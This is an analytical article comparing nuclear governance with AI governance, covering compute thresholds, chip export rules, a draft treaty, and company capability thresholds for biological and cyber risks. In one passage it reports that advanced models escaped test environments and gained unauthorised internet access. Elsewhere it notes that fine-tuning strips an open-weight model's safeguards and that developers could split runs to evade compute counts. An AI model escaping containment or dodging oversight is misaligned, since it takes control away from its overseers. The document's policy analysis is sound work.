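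Horowitz and Kahn also stress that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it are closely tied to weapons, while companies and governments can use AI in almost any sector. They accept that AI might help unskilled people towards weapons of mass destruction, though they consider this uncertain. But they point out that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to acquire such weapons, and governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. Their example also applies to measurement, since an intelligence agency could count a rival's physics graduates fairly easily but would learn almost nothing about whether the rival was building a bomb, because nearly all the graduates would be doing something else. Counting a country's AI engineers or models has the same weakness.

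### An input that exporters can't withhold

Horowitz and Kahn's second objection is about *excludability*, the extent to which someone can restrict access to a resource. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, so the countries that supply these materials can act as a cartel and refuse customers who want bombs. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Horowitz and Kahn think this concentration is temporary and expect that Chinese companies could in time match their competitors. They also cite reports that Nvidia chips are already being smuggled into China on a large scale despite export controls. Better algorithms can also improve a model without more chips.

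But governments can often measure things that they can't withhold. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite, although neither could stop the other from digging them. Similarly, chip counts could be an excellent measure even if an embargo on chips leaks. The ability to withhold something does help measurement indirectly, because a supplier who can refuse customers usually knows who they are. Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem, because a count of chips becomes less informative if developers need fewer of them each year to reach the same ability.

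Their third objection is that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines or aircraft carriers does, whereas the value of nuclear weapons is binary. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude one transforms how other countries treat it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting lead, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary from a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages dangerous all-or-nothing thinking.

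AI has no agreed endpoint from which to set a danger threshold. A danger that grows gradually can still be measured, and uranium enrichment is itself a continuous scale. But weapons designers know what happens at the top of that scale, so inspectors can work backwards from a bomb to decide how much uranium, at what level of enrichment, should worry them.

Governments could still pick a number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the two figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismological calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. Both sides at least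 knew what an underground test was, whereas governments negotiating over AI would first have to agree on what they were looking for.

### Copying

In a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, the experts Klyman and Piliero argued that nuclear governance is a poor template for AI. They say governments can track and account for nuclear materials much more fully than the components of AI. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, Digi24's Romanian report on the essay, explains that people can copy, transfer and adapt models. Klyman and Piliero add that foreign intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but that nobody can do much to stop a model from spreading once its developer has openly released it.

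Copying seriously weakens control over a model, but it doesn't stop anyone from measuring what the model can do, and in one respect it helps. Anyone with suitable equipment can download an open-weight model and test it, whereas inspectors have to travel to Iran to measure its uranium, and Iran currently won't let them. Every exact copy of a model has the same weights, so a result for one applies to all.

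The accounting used for nuclear material fails for AI models because their weights can be copied. When inspectors audit a nuclear plant, they take the stock recorded at the last visit, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the total with what they find. If someone has taken 25 kilograms of uranium, the figures won't match. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's records still look correct. Quantity also matters less for weights, because one copy can become a thousand at almost no cost, although running them all would take a lot of chips.

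Adaptation is a bigger problem for testing. Klyman and Piliero note that fine-tuning a model on dangerous data is an easy and inexpensive way to remove common safeguards, so tests of the released model may understate what a modified copy would do. Evaluators can modify the model themselves before testing, but they can't try every modification.

### Private builders and the lack of a catastrophe

States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly. The *Foreign Affairs* essay contrasts this with AI, which is developed mostly by private companies, for commercial reasons and faster than governments can regulate it. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Releasing a model doesn't kill millions of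 people within half an hour, but one executive can decide to release a model that many others then misuse. She quotes the *Foreign Affairs* experts, who find "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world.

Private ownership may make AI easier to measure, at least for the government of the country where a company is based. That government can require access by law, and the company can't opt out the way a state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than seeking international frameworks, and also harder. A rival state would benefit much less from domestic regulation, because it would depend on spying or on what that government chose to share. Anyone can see a public release, but it is a poor warning sign because companies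 release nearly all their products, including harmless ones.

Nuclear governance was also a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused nothing comparable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have recently disclosed that advanced models got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, this alarmed Washington, but the incidents are ambiguous, remote from most people's lives, and unlikely to sustain the political pressure needed for lasting oversight.

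That is mainly an argument about political will, but the lack of a catastrophe also leaves evaluators without a reference point. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, partly because states have exploded bombs, but nobody knows which score on a virology test would correspond to a real epidemic. Controlled trials can reduce this uncertainty, but evaluators can't carry one through to an actual epidemic.

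The two experts also think nuclear governance gets too much credit. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 would have them within a decade. But American pressure, backed by security guarantees, stopped South Korea and Taiwan, cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. If the experts are right, a good yardstick for AI would restrain nobody unless governments were willing and able to act on it.

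### What survives

Klyman and Piliero, critics of the comparison, agree that an advanced AI model, like a bomb, depends on finite physical inputs that few can supply. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Hatz reviews two works on whether hardware can be monitored. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, while Baker thinks verification could still become manageable if governments concentrated on hardware and developed the methods early.

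The critics' own proposals also depend on evaluators being able to tell a dangerous system from a safe one at least some of the time. Klyman and Piliero want governments to consider requiring rigorous risk assessments, in secure facilities, before companies deploy advanced models. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews test results before it approves a medicine, is a better model than the IAEA.

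Rivalry between states is also common to both technologies, and it makes a measure for AI both more valuable and harder to build. Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses, though they accept that one could develop over military applications. Daley worries about what inspections would reveal, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to check on a rival also exposes weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit.

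Verification may well be harder for AI than for uranium. An inspector can learn the enrichment level of uranium from a small sample. To learn what a training run will produce, an inspector might need to see the code, data and methods that give a developer its lead. Daley describes chips that could use cryptography to attest to how they have been used without disclosing the details, but he expects progress on one part of verification to make other parts harder. He also thinks that a state expecting a lasting lead would have no reason to accept monitoring.

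### The missing step

The table compares enrichment above 20 percent with possible steps towards a dangerous AI system, using the three properties that make enrichment a useful warning. The times for AI are rough estimates.

| Step | Do civilians need it? | How long does it take? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium from 20 to 60 percent | Hardly ever | About four weeks, in a plant that would need a year to make one bomb's material from natural uranium | Yes, with access |
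| Building a large AI data centre | Yes | A year or more | Yes, by satellite |
| Training a leading general-purpose model | Yes | Weeks to months | Partly, from its use of chips and power |
| Removing an open-weight model's safeguards | Sometimes, for research or as a hobby | Hours to days | No |
| Fine-tuning that model on weapons data | Seldom | Hours to days | No |

No step in AI development is slow, visible and suspicious all at once. Large developers take the slow, visible steps for ordinary commercial reasons. Fine-tuning on weapons data is the most suspicious step, but a few people could do it in private within days, perhaps on the same rented chips that other customers use to improve commercial chatbots.

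## Can computing power serve as the measure?

Training a leading general-purpose model takes weeks or months on thousands of expensive chips, which makes it the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to measure. The usual measure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during training. Engineers count these in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and write the very large totals as powers of ten. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Several governments have set limits on training compute or chip speed in their rules.

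### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with uranium in an appendix. In the nuclear chain, miners dig up ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and plants enrich it to a low or high level. In the AI chain, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Every stage in both chains is slow, expensive and possibly open to monitoring, and the products of both have peaceful and harmful uses. Quality is measured by enrichment level for uranium and by operations per watt for chips.

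Operations per watt is a poor match for enrichment as a measure of quality, because it describes the machine and enrichment describes the product. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that the analogy is inexact. Chips do the processing, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to the uranium being processed. On that reading, training compute corresponds to separative work, the effort a plant has spent on enrichment. Physicists have a formula for converting separative work into an enrichment level, but nobody has one for converting a number of operations into the ability to design a pathogen.

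The comparison is more useful as a guide to monitoring. Nuclear inspectors rely on serial numbers, remote cameras, visits and accounts of where material goes, and Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips from the factory to the data centre in a similar way. Chips may be easier to track in one respect, because a single company carries out some of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Enrichment capacity largely determines a state's breakout time, and the number of chips similarly sets a minimum time for training a model of a given size.

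Chips are harder to detect than uranium, and a capable model has more uses. Sastry and colleagues also see a significant threat in the release of model weights. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because a state still needs the material. But someone with moderate machine-learning skills can download a model's weights and skip the training, so a count of training compute would miss them.

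### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to calculate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data or for results of earlier calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers.

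A laboratory running 16 H100 chips at half their peak speed carries out 16 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 8 × 10^15, operations a second. The largest known training runs in late 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take this laboratory 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024, would need 116 days, also at half speed. Working with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, but the small laboratory would still need nearly a thousand years. Compute is therefore a very good way to rule out people who can't be training the largest models.

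The other method estimates training compute from the design of the model. Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of active parameters (mostly weights) × the number of *tokens*, the fragments of text that the model processes in training. The formula uses 6 because, for each token, every active parameter requires about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. A model with 400 billion active parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The two methods' estimates can differ by a factor of two even when a developer is honest. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both, since a gap of more than ten times would suggest that the developer was hiding something.

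It is harder to agree on which operations to count. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no standard, and that most estimates cover only the final run of *pre-training*, the main stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of *synthetic data*, training material produced by another model. Erben and colleagues would generally leave synthetic data out, because developers can reuse it for many models and an auditor would struggle to tell where it came from. If a developer trained ten models with 10^25 operations each and combined them into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, but they acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide operations. Two laboratories that analyse the same uranium sample should get the same percentage without settling questions like these.

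### Limits in law and policy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that used the same figure and a minimum cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. A later California law, SB 53, also uses 10^26 to define a frontier model.

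The EU set its limit ten times lower. Under the AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other rules but left these duties in place, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above the limit, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the limit to 10^26, because the current one also covers older models that they think probably pose no systemic risk.

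American export controls limit chips instead of training runs. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips by processing performance and by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on connection speed and added one on *performance density* to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

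The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for allies and caps for many other countries, and extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which had never been enforced. In December 2025 it allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. One condition in the Federal Register caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

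Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there began selling computing time to Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a company based in China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that operators already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil and those four Asian countries, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

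The unit is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes the figure of 750 to TechCrunch. At half utilisation, 750 H100s would take about ten months to reach the EU's 10^25 operations and 42 years to reach 5 × 10^26. The rule therefore allows a Chinese company to rent enough computing power for a fairly large model but not for one of the largest. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work, so a company might escape it by renting from several unconnected ones, but it would then struggle to use them all for a single training run.

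### The limits in a draft treaty

The strictest proposal comes from MIRI, which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's 2026 summary adds a ban on *post-training*, the further training of a finished model, above 10^23 operations. Countries would have to put any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

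The table shows how long a cluster of 1,000 H100s, working with 16-bit numbers at half utilisation, would take to reach each limit.

| Training compute | Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft treaty: monitoring begins | Proposal | 6 hours |
| 10^23 | Draft treaty: ban on post-training | Proposal | 2 days |
| 10^24 | Draft treaty: ban on all training | Proposal | 23 days |
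| 10^25 | EU AI Act: duties for the largest models | In force | 8 months |
| 10^26 | US executive order: reporting | Revoked | 6 years |

The draft treaty would ban training models equivalent to some that people already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B. MIRI doesn't consider existing models dangerous in the sense it has in mind, but says it set the limit low because nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. One reader of the explanation thought that 10^20 operations,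 about what a single H100 can perform in a day, might be enough to train such a system, but no government could enforce a limit that low.

The treaty's thresholds don't fit together well for small clusters. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers would need two years to reach the banned level of 10^24, which MIRI thinks might give inspectors time to notice. But they would pass the 10^22 threshold for monitoring in about a week, in a laboratory that the treaty allows to operate without monitors. MIRI admits that clusters of this size probably can't be reliably monitored. It relies partly on a separate ban on research into better training methods, so that a small secret run would have to use old ones. Inspectors would find that ban much harder to check than a count of chips.

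### What the count misses

Gupta and Reddie think that limiting compute confuses the danger with one of its inputs. Biden's executive order justified its threshold by citing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but the threshold depended only on the size of the training run. Gupta and Reddie expect such a rule to miss harmful systems below the threshold and catch harmless ones above it.

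Their clearest examples of harmful systems below the threshold are military. The small models that Ukraine uses have millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which is roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Training a model on the Zhousidun dataset would also take far fewer than 10^25 operations. Gupta and Reddie argue that cheap systems like these matter more in war than the largest chatbots, because they let an army destroy equipment that costs far more than the drones it loses.

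These cases show convincingly that weapons integration does not require large amounts of training compute. A drone's targeting model would fall below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary university research. The cases provide much less evidence about weapons assistance or decisive power, the dangers that people who favour compute thresholds usually have in mind. Sastry and colleagues accept that specialised military AI needs other controls.

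Gupta and Reddie also cite two Chinese language models, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, which they describe as state of the art although their developers used chips that complied with American export controls. This is good evidence that the controls did not stop China from building strong models. It doesn't show that counting operations fails, since slower chips perform the same number of operations but take longer. DeepSeek-R1's training run is a more serious problem for the measure. It used about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the European and the former American thresholds, so officials who looked only at large training runs would have ignored one of the most discussed models of 2025.

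Gupta and Reddie's remaining argument is political. Because the government never defined the weaponisation it wanted to prevent, nobody had to show that a change in the rules was safe. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations, but did not discuss whether this would make weapons easier to build. Sales of the H200 to China then became a negotiation over revenue. They think a threshold tied to tests of dangerous capabilities would be harder to bargain away, since officials would need evidence to change it.

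Defining the danger may not be enough to keep a limit in place. The 20 percent limit on exported reactor fuel came from a specific worry about bombs, and the United States still abandoned it within a few years. A definition does give critics a standard to cite when a government abandons a limit. But a government that wants to sell chips can also dispute test results, probably more easily than it can dispute a count of operations.

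### The same ability from fewer operations

Algorithmic progress is the bigger problem for a fixed threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, an ability that first required 10^26 operations would require 10^25 after about two years and 10^24 after about four, whereas the separative work needed to enrich a given quantity of uranium to a given level stays fixed.

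*Distillation*, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the count even less reliable. The small model acquires some of the larger one's ability, but the approach Erben and colleagues recommend leaves the compute used to train the larger model out of the total. Fine-tuning also adds little to the count. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, which is less than 10^23 operations for a model trained with 10^25. This may be why MIRI wanted a separate limit on post-training.

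Since late 2024 developers have also improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which uses more *test-time compute*. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that a model can do many tasks with a lot of reasoning that it can't do with a little. Two copies of the same model have the same training compute, but a user who can afford to run one for much longer may get far more dangerous help from it. Running a model also gets cheaper over time, so more users can afford that help.

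Erben and colleagues find that these trends and others give reasons both to lower and to raise a threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, so that it keeps covering models of the same ability. Reasons to raise it are that the number of large models keeps growing while a regulator's staff is limited, and that society may adapt to an ability and make it less dangerous. They favour raising the threshold and using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year.

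Whether a computing threshold should rise with the size of the largest models depends on the danger. Once companies have repaired the software flaws that a model can find, the next model with the same skill may do little harm. Help with making a pathogen stays about as dangerous for years, because vaccines and better ventilation take that long to provide. A rising threshold would not cover a newer, more efficient model that gave a novice the same help.

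### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly agree that the thresholds don't measure danger. Pistillo and colleagues call training compute a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. On this view, officials use a high count to decide which models to examine, then test those models to judge the danger. The EU's law works partly this way. A developer above 10^25 can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds.

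The main advantage of a computing-power threshold is early warning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the run will cross a threshold, and the run usually lasts two to four months. A regulator could therefore have several months to prepare its tests before anyone can test the model. Thresholds also exempt small companies and academics, who can't afford large runs.

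Some evidence supports using computing power as a filter. Pruet and colleagues observe that the developers who spend most on computing have been the first to reach important levels of capability, and that abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, officials who test the few largest models will usually learn about a new danger before smaller developers can reproduce it. False alarms do little harm, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing.

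But officials then have to act on what they learn, because the filter will not catch the smaller models that follow. Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to erode many of these controls, and suggest that governing compute may delay the spread of an ability but not prevent it. They want governments to use the delay to build defences. A compute threshold therefore gives useful warning of what AI will soon be able to do, but little warning of who intends to do it, because a terrorist group would most likely use a model that someone else had trained.

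The filter also depends on developers reporting honestly. Cloud companies already keep records that a regulator could use to estimate the size of a customer's training run. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could split its work between several cloud companies. No government would notify the EU of a secret military project, though a project large enough to cross the threshold would need a data centre that a rival might spot.

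### Measuring a whole country

For rivalry between states, the size of a single training run may matter less than how much computing a country can use. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking two national figures. *National Inference Compute* would be the rate at which a country can keep producing output from AI models of a given quality. *Compute Mobilization Latency* would be the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and having that capacity running. They propose the second figure because a country with many chips scattered among private companies might be slower in a crisis than a rival whose army already has access to fewer chips.

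Mobilisation latency resembles breakout time, and it would be a better guide to a sudden military threat than a count of chips, but it would be much harder to estimate. A rival would need to know about contracts, emergency powers and the software that armed forces use, and a government might not know its own country's latency until it tried to mobilise. National Inference Compute would be easier to approximate from chip sales and electricity use, but a country could have a very high figure because its companies run popular chatbots.

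The paper sets no level for either measure at which a rival should worry. It lists two unanswered questions: how much computing is needed to reach important capabilities, and whether AI will improve gradually or abruptly as resources grow. If AI improves gradually, a rival with twice the computing power would gain a moderate advantage. A small lead could matter enormously if the improvement is abrupt, and governments would badly need to know where the jump occurs.

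## Which AI capabilities have been proposed as thresholds?

Officials can use a limit on computing power to choose which models to examine, but they then have to decide what result would worry them. The leading AI companies have tried to settle this in advance with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer should strengthen its protections. Anthropic published its first set in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026, describes the principle as "if-then". For example, if a model's biological skills could help someone make a dangerous weapon, then the company should tighten its safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. Karnofsky adds that a developer should delay release, or even development, if the safeguards aren't ready.

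Capability thresholds stay valid as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can coach a novice through making a nerve agent meets the threshold no matter how little computation its training used. They give less warning than compute thresholds, though, because developers can't test for a skill until they have trained a model.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, an existing kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

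A model crosses the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts most people would now need to design a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, which would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. In 2025 the corresponding threshold concerned help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic revised the wording again in May 2026 so that it more closely matched the threat it was worried about.

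OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, the High threshold for biology and chemistry covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat. Google's 2024 threshold, as quoted by Karnofsky, covered a model that significantly enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

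| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help | Which weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2026, existing weapons | Someone with, for example, a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly help" | Chemical or biological, potentially catastrophic |
| Anthropic 2026, new weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The best AI of 2023 | Replaces a leading specialist | As damaging as COVID-19, or worse |
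| OpenAI 2025, High | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Google 2024, first level | A non-expert | "Other means" | "Significantly enabling" | Known biological threats that could cause severe harm |

The companies also differ on what should happen when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. Anthropic maintains a package of protections called ASL-3 at its lower threshold. The package includes software that screens conversations for dangerous content, exemptions for vetted users, payments to people who find ways round the safeguards, and security against theft. At the higher threshold, Anthropic extends these protections to more kinds of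 use and advises policymakers on how to detect the most worrying routes to a new weapon.

Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the industry as a whole than it commits to itself. It says a developer whose model crosses the higher threshold should make a convincing case that the model would not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require much stronger protection of the weights. But it says it can't commit to this alone, because if careful companies paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic's higher threshold therefore triggers a response only slightly stricter than its lower one does, although it describes a much worse danger.

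### Cyberattacks, and the first Critical model

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its other two thresholds concern automated research and sabotage by AI systems. OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets".

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model could reach the Critical level. It could find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human intervention. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

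On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, was still on hold. A separate security incident had contributed to these decisions. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

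OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release with stronger protections against harmful use. Crossing the threshold changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it. OpenAI deserves credit for acting while it was still unsure, but outsiders had to rely on the company to tell them that the threshold had been crossed. A rival government could not have tested Astra in early August, and an intelligence agency that wanted to know about it would have had to spy on OpenAI.

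OpenAI's September summary of the threshold was also looser than its August definition. It replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps, and it left out the requirement to find flaws of every severity. OpenAI may have written the summary for a general audience, but nobody outside the company can tell which version its evaluators applied.

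The threshold separates models by capability but cannot separate attackers from defenders. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a second Critical model to a small group of vetted customers in November. The model was built specifically to find and exploit flaws, and OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown ones in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity and has begun to fix.

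### Tripwires and the hardest possible test

Karnofsky objected in 2024 that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He didn't blame them, since thorough research might have taken years while models kept improving. To start a more open discussion, he proposed six capabilities as tripwires. The first two are advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and helping a moderately resourced state deploy far more damaging ones. The next two are greatly improving such a state's cyberattacks, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. The fifth is making professional persuasion much cheaper, which he would measure by votes changed per dollar, for example. The last is automating AI research.

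OpenAI's three tracked categories cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability keeps the list practical, but it could exclude a real danger that nobody has yet learned to measure. Karnofsky leaves out some dangers for a different reason. He expects banks, for instance, to improve detection in response to early AI fraud before the losses become enormous.

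His most useful idea is the *limit eval*, the hardest test of a dangerous ability that evaluators could practically run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A trial like this is slow and expensive, so evaluators would mostly use cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. If a model can't identify the right laboratory equipment, for example, it can't guide an amateur through the whole procedure, and evaluators can stop there. Passing a cheaper test proves very little, because the model may still fail at a later step.

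A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, since real attackers face problems that a controlled trial leaves out. Karnofsky thinks developers should nevertheless assume that the model probably has the dangerous ability, because no harder test is available. This gives a fairly clear rule for when to act, but someone has to judge whether the safe task is as difficult as the dangerous one. Experts who know how hard a particular weapon is to make may not be free to say so, and a test based on an easier task would lead developers to act too early.

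### Lines well short of the danger

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise them to leave a margin of safety below the point where the danger begins, because evaluators may underestimate a risk and safeguards may work less well than a developer expects. They prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to waiting for better data, and where the evidence is unclear they would err on the side of safety. They recommend how to set thresholds but do not set any themselves.

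Raman and colleagues also want the thresholds to reflect risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Setting a capability threshold involves a hidden judgement about how much risk is acceptable, because whoever sets it has decided that anything below it is safe enough. Stating the acceptable risk openly would let other people dispute it. However, they admit that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. Their idea of intolerable risk also extends well beyond weaponisation, to large-scale discrimination and unwelcome changes in social values.

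For uranium, an engineer can calculate the margin from the enrichment work still to be done. Anthropic once tried to do something similar for AI. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, to detect models approaching a threshold before they reached it. Effective compute combines growth in training compute with gains from better algorithms, so three times the training compute and three times the efficiency give nine times the effective compute.

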